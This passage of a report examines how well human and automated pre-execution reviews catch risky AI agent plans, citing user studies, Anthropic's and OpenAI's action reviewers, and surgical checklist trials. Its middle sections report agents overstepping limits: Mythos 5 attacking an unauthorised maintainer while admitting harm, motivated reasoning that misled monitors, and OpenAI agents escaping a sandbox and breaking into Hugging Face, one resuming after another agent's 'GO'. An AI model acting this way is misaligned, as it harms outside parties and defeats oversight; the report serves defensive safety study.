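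The participants were crowdworkers whose only stake in the tasks was a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. Unlike the administrator in the customer database example, they had no special knowledge of the systems involved. However, the researchers excluded four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans, which may make editing look a little better than it was.

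Participants in the experiment could edit a plan but could not refuse it, and whether to refuse is the main decision in a pre-execution risk review. The experiment also measured whether runs were correct, so setting an alarm for the wrong day counted the same as sending money to the wrong place. He and colleagues show that ordinary users are poor at recognising a flawed plan, which is some reason to doubt the review's value, but they don't show how often a reviewer would stop a dangerous run.

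### Looking for errors after the run

In Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI, the agent makes a plan and the user approves it before the agent carries it out. According to *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user must also approve each irreversible action, such as uploading a file, and any new plan the agent makes during the run.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this system, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave the agent several web tasks and could edit its plans. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three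 got the right figure. As with the trip to Japan, the mistake came from a decision the agent made after planning.

The second study tested ways to present a finished run to someone who has to check it. Participants saw the agent's answer to a question, with one of three summaries of its work, and judged whether the answer was correct. They could always consult the full record of the run.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
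| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The comparison is rough, because each summary came with different questions and the times include thinking aloud. But the participants' explanations help account for the flowchart's low score. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A plan also describes a process, so its reader can make the same mistake before the run. A risk review might therefore do better to list the agent's assumptions, such as "a customer with no recent orders is inactive", than to describe its steps in more detail.

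The third study tested this idea more strictly, with a newer model, GPT-5, and 12 new participants. Each participant judged four answers in the standard display and four in a redesigned one, which listed the requirements and assumptions and linked them to the evidence. Half the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the standard display and 77% with the new one, too small a difference to mean much in a study of this size.

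The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. The small gain came entirely from the correct answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the standard display and none with the new one. The average judgement took just under four minutes with either display, but people who found an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new one.

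The redesign made people more confident when they missed an error. Their average confidence in those cases was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the standard one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to this. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent was wrong to report that it had been met. An agent's risk assessment of its own plan has the same weakness.

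Unlike plan reviewers, these participants could look up the answer in a browser, and many did. A reviewer can check the facts a plan depends on, but not the result of a run that hasn't happened.

### Errors planted in code

A more direct way to measure a hit rate is to plant errors and count how many people find them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues did this with agent-written code in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills completed six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

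Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%, which happens to be close to the 40% in the cost example. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The hit rate also varied widely with the defect, from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. A hit rate for human review is therefore of little use without a description of the reviewers and the defects.

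People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the code, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of checking would catch more errors. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An approver's confidence that a plan is safe may be just as unreliable.

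Reviewers may lose the alertness that follows a visible failure after just one uneventful review, though the numbers are small. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second half. Practice could explain some of that rise, but an organisation could easily copy the procedure by telling reviewers what happened after they approved a run.

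Plans could be easier to check than code because they are usually shorter, or harder because a reviewer can't test them by running them. No experiment described here planted dangerous steps in an agent's plan and counted how many experts refused to approve it.

### Planning together with an agent

In some newer systems, the user helps write the plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists this as one of four forms of oversight among software developers, alongside setting limits in advance, monitoring the run and reviewing the output. Developers draft plans with the agent or give it part of a solution so that they share an understanding of the task. Joint planning could prevent misunderstandings like the one over "old" customer records, even if nobody is looking for risks.

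Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Cocoa*, built a document editor in which a scientist and an agent write a plan together and divide up the steps. The user can correct the result of one step before the agent relies on it in the next, and can revise the rest of the plan at any point. In a lab study, 16 researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat assistant and about as easy to use. Another seven used it in their own work for a week. The main results are about control and convenience and don't include a hit rate. But the design does address the problem that made the trip to Japan fail, because even if the itinerary doesn't exist when the user approves the plan, the user can check it before the hotels are booked.

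*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether people can repair a bad plan. The researchers gave 13 people at an industry research lab eight questions, each with a plan that could contain errors, and asked them to revise the plan and produce the right answer. Participants used two versions of a planning tool, one with extra features for changing part of a plan or restructuring it. The extra features reduced some of the effort, but people produced slightly better plans with the basic version. The researchers scored the finished plans and answers but did not measure what share of the errors people found.

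Ten of the 13 participants preferred to inspect and clean up the plan before running anything, while the other three ran it early and used the failures as a guide. Sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, including training and questionnaires. Within a single session, as participants tired, they went from checking intermediate results carefully to accepting answers that looked plausible, even though they used language models frequently and had described themselves as fairly careful checkers.

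He, Kim and colleagues also tested what happens after a reviewer gives the right correction. They took plans that worked, broke each one in a known way, and told a model how to repair it. On arithmetic problems, the repaired plans led to the correct answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, and about 55% of the time when it saw and rewrote only the selected part. The cost example assumes that 90% of objections prevent the harm, which may be too high if the agent revises the plan and nobody reads the new version.

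Other work favours involving the user during the run. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* describes Pista, a spreadsheet agent that lets the user intervene at each step. In a comparison with an ordinary agent, 16 people using Pista detected errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. However, stepping through every action takes up the user's attention for the whole run, which removes much of the reason for using an agent.

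### Problematic actions and harm

Only one of these experiments, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measured something close to harm. In it, 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four forms of oversight. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based forms, but those forms did not improve people's ability to intervene successfully as much once such an action was visible.

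This is the best evidence from these experiments for agreeing on a plan first. It also fits poorly with the idea that plans help mainly by making people better supervisors. The benefit seems to arise earlier, perhaps because users correct the plan or because an agent with an agreed plan has less room to improvise. Chen and colleagues found that intervention depended partly on whether people could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

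A problematic action can do anything from no damage to a great deal, and none of these experiments measured how much harm a review prevented. They therefore can't show how much an organisation would save by requiring someone to approve an agent's plan.

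## Agents and other models as risk assessors

Unlike the people in those experiments, a model can read a plan in seconds and doesn't get tired. An organisation could therefore have the agent assess the risks of its own task, or have a separate automated reviewer do it. The evidence so far favours the separate reviewer, mainly because agents often recognise a risk and carry on anyway.

### A replayed attack

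An ideal experiment would have some agents write a risk assessment before starting, let others start immediately, and compare the two groups on damage done and tasks completed. None of the studies described here did this. The nearest substitute comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking exercise, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident to test whether clearer information about the risk would have stopped the model.

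When a run grows too long for a model's working memory, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, and the agent continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. They corrected misleading words, such as "personas" for real people, and then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. The model then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so nothing it did reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the exercise.

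After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it attacked as often as before. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 runs.

Because the summary acted as the agent's own notes, the replay resembles a test of a plan with a risk statement attached. The statement changed the model's answers but not its actions, possibly because the notes still listed the attack among the next steps. If so, adding a risk section to a plan may achieve little unless someone also removes the dangerous step.

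Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was a real person, three models' answers clearly conflicted with their actions. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it more often suspected that it was in a safety test.

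A mandatory risk assessment could still help agents that never consider the danger. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in the replay contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In the other runs, a required question about harm would at least have raised the subject.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. Among runs with an attack, the share that included reasoning about real-world harm ranged from 40% for Mythos 5 to 99% for GPT-6 Astra. Such reasoning did not always prevent an attack, but these percentages leave out the runs in which it led the agent to stop. When Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra held back, they mainly said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos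 5 mostly cited practical obstacles.

The simulation makes some of these results hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real system.

### Recorded doubts in the OpenAI incident

Something similar happened outside a simulation in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. One agent noted that it was using a leaked credential against an unrelated company and called this "arguably unauthorized". It added that the action could be risky, then cited its goal and continued.

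Another agent did pause, writing, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". A different agent then posted "GO", with a six-minute deadline, on a message board that the agents had improvised. The paused agent treated the message as authorisation and resumed, although the sender had no authority. It had identified the risk correctly, but no person was there to decide whether it should continue.

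Other agents refused, including one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and wrote that it would not take part. Some took destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI gives these as examples, not counts, so they don't show what share of the agents with doubts stopped.

The agents wrote these doubts while working, not in a review beforehand. An agent that acts on its doubts only some of the time could still give a reviewer useful information. That is a reason to collect an agent's risk assessment without letting the agent decide what to do about it.

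### What did restrain agents

Some additions to an agent's instructions had a much larger effect than the 16 clarifications. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack the people concerned, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic replayed parts of other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

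OpenAI compared the simple set-up it uses to test research models with the one its customers get, which has standing instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

| What the researchers added | Model | Effect on harmful actions |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 16 clarifications about the target and the risk | Mythos 5 | None. It continued in 25 of 25 runs |
| The same clarifications and an order not to attack | Mythos 5 | It continued in 3 of 25 runs |
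| Clues that the attack was unauthorised | Opus 4.7 | A significant drop |
| OpenAI's customer software and standing instructions | OpenAI models | A drop to as little as 1% of the original rate, or less |

These comparisons don't measure how much legitimate work the agents still completed. OpenAI's experiments were preliminary and changed the software and the instructions together, so the instructions may not account for the whole effect. The table also shows how much models differ. Mythos 5 carried on despite a note that its target was unauthorised, while clues of that kind made a real difference to Opus 4.7's behaviour.

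Operators should therefore turn each risk into an instruction. For example, the warning "Some customers may hold unspent gift cards" could become "Do not archive any customer with an unspent balance." An instruction that fails in 3 out of 25 runs is still too unreliable for a high-stakes run, so the operator would also need the restricted database account.

### Why the acting agent is a poor judge

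Mythos 5's answers about its target became less accurate as the attack went on. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned it after every turn of the 25 runs with all the clarifications. The later the turn, the more often the model said that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. New evidence doesn't explain the change. A second model, Opus 5, reviewed the tool outputs and judged that they gave evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence for a link in one.

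The researchers call this motivated reasoning because the errors favoured finishing the task. They found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding tool, but many human programmers have one too.

Telling the agent to investigate first didn't solve the problem. In another test, the researchers told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real and report what they found. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models usually concluded that the maintainer was real. The investigation took place in a simulation, so it is not certain which answer was more reasonable. But the result suggests that a longer risk assessment from the same model may only add arguments for going ahead.

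Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from one incident, without the rest of the run. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the acting agent, which was the same model but was already partway through the task.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. It may therefore admit less in a written risk assessment, which is meant to inform an outside reader.

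*AURA* (2025) takes self-assessment further by letting an agent calculate a risk score for an action. The agent rates the action on several dimensions, weights the ratings by context and combines them into one number, which guides the choice of safeguards. The framework also uses human feedback and a memory of earlier decisions. Scores make it easier to compare runs and set a threshold for human review. But if the acting agent supplies the ratings, any bias it has in favour of finishing the task will carry over into the score.

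### How Anthropic's auto mode decides

An automated reviewer has a narrower job than the agent, because it doesn't have to complete the task. Claude Code's auto mode checks individual actions. Each proposed action goes through up to four stages:

1. The software checks a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and any narrow permissions that the user has set. Actions on the list run immediately.
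2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, since the project's version history lets the user inspect and reverse them.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, a model that answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it sees no problem, the action runs.
4. If the filter flags the action, the same model looks at the same information again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.

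In the last stage, the model checks the action against more than twenty blocking rules, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. It has to judge a command by what it would do rather than how it looks. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

If the agent in the customer database example ran under auto mode, it could edit a script in the project without a check. A command to count inactive customers would go to the fast filter and probably pass. The command to delete 61,300 customers should reach the slower stage, where the model would check whether the request authorised it. Under Anthropic's rules, "clean up old customer records" does not authorise a mass deletion.

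Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic hides the tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. As a result, when an agent proposes to cancel a particular job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job number in a search or made it up. Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer only the actions. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

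Later evidence supports hiding the explanations. Anthropic used three of its own incidents to test a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning. The monitors missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and the attack therefore harmed nobody. A reviewer that reads a plan along with the agent's arguments for it could make the same mistake.

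### Error rates and vague consent

Auto mode's second look greatly reduces needless stops but lets through more actions that are dangerous. Anthropic tested it on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company, as well as the 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 overeager ones mentioned earlier.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
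| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample is missing dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for a reviewer to catch.

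Whether the second stage is worth having depends on the stakes. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 actions reaching the reviewer is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the fast filter alone would stop about one more dangerous action than the two stages together, and about 810 more harmless ones. If each needless stop costs $200, as in the earlier cost example, using the filter alone is worthwhile only if stopping the extra dangerous action prevents a loss of more than about $155,000. It isn't worthwhile for everyday programming, but it could be for a run that could destroy a company's customer records. In auto mode, a needless stop usually costs far less than $200, because the agent looks for another way to do the job.

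In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer saw that the action would delete something or overwrite shared work, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried to overwrite the project's shared history. The request was related to the action but didn't authorise it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to fix this, but found no version that gained more than it lost.

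Acting agents also make this mistake. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated system for testing agents, examined 19 failures in which an agent misread the user's intention. In every case, the agent was under deadline pressure, treated an exploratory or ambiguous request as permission to act, and changed something without asking. If an agent and its reviewer both read "clean up" as permission to delete, the review adds little protection against this mistake.

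A specific plan could reduce the ambiguity. Once a person has approved "archive at most 52,400 records and delete nothing", a reviewer no longer has to guess what "clean up" covers. But approving a vague plan could make matters worse, because the approval would look like consent to whatever the agent did under it. The wording of an approved plan may therefore be as important for automated review as for human review.

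Anthropic says that its auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. It intends the feature for people who would otherwise turn off permission checks, and for tasks where manual approval isn't worth the effort.

### OpenAI's auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called auto-review. The agent works inside a sandbox and sends a request to a separate reviewing agent when it needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as contact a website. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer takes over only the decision on the request, while the sandbox and its limits stay the same.

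*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) says a separate agent should review actions because training rewards the main agent for completing tasks, so it may treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, which also makes it easier to test and improve.

In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and need no approval. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects seven. After four of the rejections, the agent finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops and asks the user, so a person has to deal with three requests instead of 720.

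On real requests that users had approved, auto-review agreed 99.1% of the time. The remaining 0.9% is a rough false alarm rate, although the users may have been wrong to approve some of those requests. Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour. Auto mode's rate was lower, at 83%, but the cases are not comparable. Anthropic's reviewer did better on artificial cases (94.3%) than on real ones, although the artificial cases involved a different kind of danger.

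Auto-review scored 96.1% on a harder test that followed whole runs, but it only had to reject one action in a run to succeed. A reviewer that gets several chances will catch more bad runs than its score on single actions suggests. The extra chances help less if the errors share a cause, as they do with vague consent, and don't help at all if the first dangerous action is irreversible.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review is not a security guarantee and isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. It also doesn't cover anything the agent does inside the sandbox. For the customer database, the sandbox therefore must not contain a working password to the live system.

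### Testing the reviewers on real incidents

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran auto-review on a set of the agents' recorded runs. In these preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. It was inactive during the incident because OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

This is encouraging because the actions were real and the agents highly capable. But OpenAI says only "most" and doesn't give a hit rate, the number of runs, or the share of harmless actions that the reviewer would also have stopped. Recordings also can't show how an agent would have responded to a refusal. In a live run, it would have done something else, possibly something safer. However, these agents rarely gave up, so blocking one action might not have ended the danger.

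Anthropic did the same with auto mode and found that it would have blocked two of the company's three main incidents. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the miss shows that a reviewer with a low error rate on everyday work can still fail on a rare, high-stakes run.

### Reviewing whole plans

Auto mode and auto-review both judge single actions. A reviewer of whole plans could refuse a run before the agent has done anything. In *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025) built such a reviewer, Safiron, and a test for it, Pre-Exec Bench. They argue for reviewing at the planning stage because some harm is severe once the agent has acted, and most existing safeguards apply only after that point.

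Because collections of dangerous plans were scarce, Huang and colleagues made their own. A program called AuraGen writes a harmless plan, inserts a particular type of risk at a chosen level of difficulty, and uses another model to discard poor examples. Their reviewer, Safiron, combines a guard model with an adapter that lets it handle plans from different planning models. Pre-Exec Bench uses human-checked scenarios to test whether a reviewer can detect a risky plan, name the type of risk, and explain it, including when the plan comes from an unfamiliar planner. Safiron did consistently better than strong alternatives on this benchmark.

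That result shows that training on artificial plans helps, but it can't be used to predict how much harm a plan reviewer would prevent. *TRACE* (2026) describes data in which each plan is labeled safe or risky, along with the type of risk. The program made the risky plans by inserting a danger, which might be a step that emails customer records to a stranger. The test therefore measures s, the cost formula's hit rate on visible dangers, when v is close to 1. It would not reproduce the problem with the 8,900 imported customers, because nothing in that plan looked wrong.

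Still, automated review could cost little enough to be worthwhile for much smaller potential losses. Suppose a model could judge plans as well as auto mode judges actions, with a hit rate of 83% and a false alarm rate of 0.4%, at ten cents a plan. With the other invented figures unchanged, the review would break even at a potential loss of about $240, compared with $33,000 for the human reviewer. An organisation could afford to review every plan automatically and send only the doubtful ones to a person. But 63% of the expected harm would remain, mostly because half of the dangers don't appear in the plan.

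### Plans compared with actions

An action reviewer can catch some of those hidden dangers because it checks the agent's next action after the agent has learned more about the system. *StepGuard* (2026) lists the information such a reviewer can use: the user's request, the available tools, all the agent's previous actions and their results, and the proposed next action. It also distinguishes the presence of a risk from an unsafe decision. An agent may read a web page containing hostile instructions and correctly ignore them, and a reviewer that stopped every such run would raise many false alarms. A plan reviewer needs to make the same distinction, since a plan to delete records after testing a backup contains a risk but also addresses it.

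An agent can act unsafely even after making a plan that looks safe. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* examined eight failures by Claude Haiku 4.5, half of which mainly involved choosing the wrong tool. For that model, it suggests blocking restricted tools at the final step "even after an apparently safe plan". This fits the earlier finding that agents often depart from their plans, so checks on actions should continue after a plan is approved.

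Plan review has an advantage over action review when many harmless-looking actions add up to a dangerous run, because the plan shows the actions together. It also lets the reviewer question the purpose of the task. An action reviewer may not see the first delete command until the agent has spent hours preparing for it.

No study described here gave the same dangerous runs to both kinds of reviewer, so their hit rates can't be compared directly. A fair test would need pairs of similar tasks, one safe and one dangerous, because otherwise a reviewer could score well by blocking anything that sounded alarming. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses 316 such pairs, covering household tasks, requests for help with crimes such as fraud, and ordinary computer work. Its reviewer checks single actions and, like Anthropic's, doesn't see the agent's reasoning, but someone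 could build a similar set for plans.

### After the reviewer objects

The benefit of a review also depends on what happens to a rejected run. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, a blocked action ends the run, and so does a reviewer that crashes or takes too long. This is the safest choice, but every false alarm wastes a whole run.

Auto mode and auto-review instead give the agent the reason for a refusal and let it try something safer. Under auto-review, the agent finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time. To limit retries, Anthropic's auto mode brings in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, and ends the run if no user is available.

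*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) gives the agent more responsibility. The reviewer describes the problem but not how serious it is, and the agent must either refuse the task or propose a corrected action, which the reviewer then checks. This again relies on the agent's judgement of its own task, but the agent can't approve its own correction.

A rejected plan is easier to handle than a rejected action because the agent hasn't acted yet and can rewrite the plan with little effort. A reviewer that checks individual actions may have to step in after the agent has archived half the records in a database, and stopping then could leave the database in a worse state than finishing or never starting.

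## Trials and population studies of surgical checklists

None of the experiments with people or models counted the harm that a review prevented, but researchers have done so in hospitals by comparing deaths and complications with and without a surgical checklist. Surgical teams around the world now go through this short safety list aloud. Complications often fell after hospitals adopted it. The evidence on deaths is weaker, and the benefit seems to depend largely on whether the team discusses the items or only fills in the form.

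### The three pauses of the WHO checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, fits on one page and takes a few minutes, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*. The team goes through it in three parts, pausing for each. The table follows the version that Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, with examples of errors each pause could catch.

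| Pause | Who speaks | What they confirm | Errors it could catch |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Sign in, before the anaesthetic | At least the nurse and the anaesthetist | Identity, consent, operation and marked site; allergies; a working oxygen monitor; readiness for breathing problems and heavy bleeding | Preparing the wrong patient, giving a drug that causes an allergic reaction, having no fluids ready |
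| Time out, before the first cut | The whole team | Everyone's name and role; patient, site and operation again; antibiotics within the past hour; scans on display; expected difficulties | Operating on the wrong side, an avoidable infection, a difficult step that only the surgeon expected |
| Sign out, before the patient leaves the room | The nurse reads the items aloud; surgeon, nurse and anaesthetist discuss recovery | Name of the operation, counts of sponges and instruments, specimen labels, equipment faults | Leaving a sponge inside the patient, mixing up a biopsy, using faulty equipment again |

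Most of the items are facts that someone can check in seconds. The time out also has an open-ended part. The surgeon describes critical or unexpected steps and the likely blood loss, the anaesthetist raises concerns about this patient, and the nurses report on sterility and equipment. This part is closest to a pre-execution risk review because it lets people with different knowledge mention what the others have missed, as the database administrator did with the 8,900 imported customers. The sign out has no equivalent in such a review because it happens after the work.

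### The first test, in eight hospitals

Haynes and colleagues tried the checklist at hospitals in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. Each hospital followed several hundred consecutive patients aged 16 or over, took between a week and a month to introduce the checklist, and then followed several hundred more.

The share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The study recorded fewer than 100 deaths among 7,688 patients, so the size of the fall in deaths is quite uncertain.

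This was a before-and-after study. Haynes and colleagues did not randomly assign the checklist to operating rooms because the habit would have spread from one room to the next. They kept the study under a year to limit the effect of gradual improvements in care, and the result held when they removed any one hospital from the analysis. People may work more carefully when they know someone is studying them. The result did not depend on whether an observer was in the room, but the staff still knew that their hospital was trying something new.

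Results from individual hospitals suggest some of what changed. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic steps, such as counting sponges. One hospital in a poorer country gave antibiotics correctly to 30% of patients before adopting the checklist and 96% afterwards, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Antibiotics probably explain much of that drop. But at one hospital in a rich country, staff completed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%.

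The six steps can't explain the second hospital's improvement. The new team conversations might, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before, but so might chance or some other change at the hospital. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how consistently the teams carried out the introductions and briefings, so their data can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of the steps.

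### Studies with a comparison group

The Dutch SURPASS checklist has nearly 100 items covering the hospital stay from admission to discharge (InSight+, 2010). Six hospitals adopted it, and five others supplied data over the same period without using it. In the six that adopted it, the share of patients with at least one complication fell from 15.4% to 10.6%, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Outcomes in the other five did not change.

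A nationwide improvement in surgery is an unlikely explanation, because it would have shown up in all 11 hospitals. However, assignment was not random, and the six hospitals that used the checklist may have had keener staff. SURPASS also includes many checks, including some on medication and aftercare, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of a single pause before an operation.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every group starts without the new practice. At set intervals, one more group adopts it, in random order, and keeps it until the trial ends, by which time all the groups have it. For most of the trial, some groups use the practice while others don't, so an improvement across the whole organisation appears in both. The random order also prevents the most enthusiastic group from volunteering to go first. The design suits a practice that managers already intend to introduce everywhere.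 Its main weakness is that most of the data without the practice comes from the early months and most of the data with it from the later ones, so researchers still have to adjust for time.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports such a trial in two Norwegian hospitals. The five groups were the surgical specialties of orthopaedics, heart and chest surgery, neurosurgery, general surgery and urology. After three months of normal work, the specialties adopted the checklist one at a time, three to four weeks apart. The trial covered 2,212 operations before adoption and 3,083 after.

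Haugen and colleagues found that the complication rate fell from 19.9% before the checklist was adopted to 12.4% across all operations afterward, whether or not the team used it. The rate was 11.5% in the 2,263 operations in which the team completed all three parts, which implies a rate of about 15% in the 820 operations in which the team skipped some or all of the checklist. That is well below 19.9%, so either partial use helped or something else improved at the same time.

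The mix of patients also changed, with orthopaedic operations rising from 33% to 55% of the total, partly because of the order in which the specialties adopted the list. After adjusting for specialty, the patients' health, the date and other factors, Haugen and colleagues still found that the odds of a complication were about half as high with the list. The published range is probably too narrow, because five groups are very few for a randomised trial and the analysis didn't allow for similarities among patients in the same group.

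The death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance. It fell from 1.9% to 0.2% at the smaller hospital and barely changed at the larger one. Operations took no longer with the checklist than before, and patients went home 0.8 days earlier on average.

de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found only one other randomised trial when they reviewed the research on the WHO list. It covered 700 patients in India who had surgery on the digestive system. Deaths were 10.0% without the list and 5.7% with it, a statistically significant difference. The total complication rate, 52% against 46%, did not differ significantly, but patients in the checklist group had fewer serious complications.

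### Results across whole health systems

Trials show how well a surgical checklist can work in hospitals that agreed to take part in research. Ontario, South Carolina and Scotland each introduced checklists across a large population, and the results varied.

| Place | Comparison | Size | Deaths |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Ontario | Three months before and three months after each hospital adopted the list | 215,741 operations in 101 hospitals | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
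| South Carolina | Hospitals that completed a support programme and hospitals that did not | 14 and 44 hospitals | 3.38% to 2.84%, against 3.5% to 3.71% |
| Scotland | Trend in the national death rate, 2000 to 2014 | 6.8 million operations | 0.76% to 0.46% |

The death rates aren't comparable between places, because the studies counted different kinds of operation and followed patients in different ways.

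In Ontario, neither the fall in deaths nor the small fall in complications, from 3.86% to 3.82%, was statistically significant. The checklist did not halve deaths there, whereas it seemed to in the first study. A rough calculation from the published rates gives a plausible range from almost no change in deaths to a fall of nearly a fifth, so the result does not prove that the checklist doesn't work on a large scale, although people often cite it as proof.

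An effect inside that range could still be well worth the time the checklist takes, even if a very large study cannot confirm it. If the checklist caused the whole drop from 0.71% to 0.65%, it would save one life in about 1,700 operations. At three minutes per operation, that is roughly 83 hours of a surgical team's time for each life saved.

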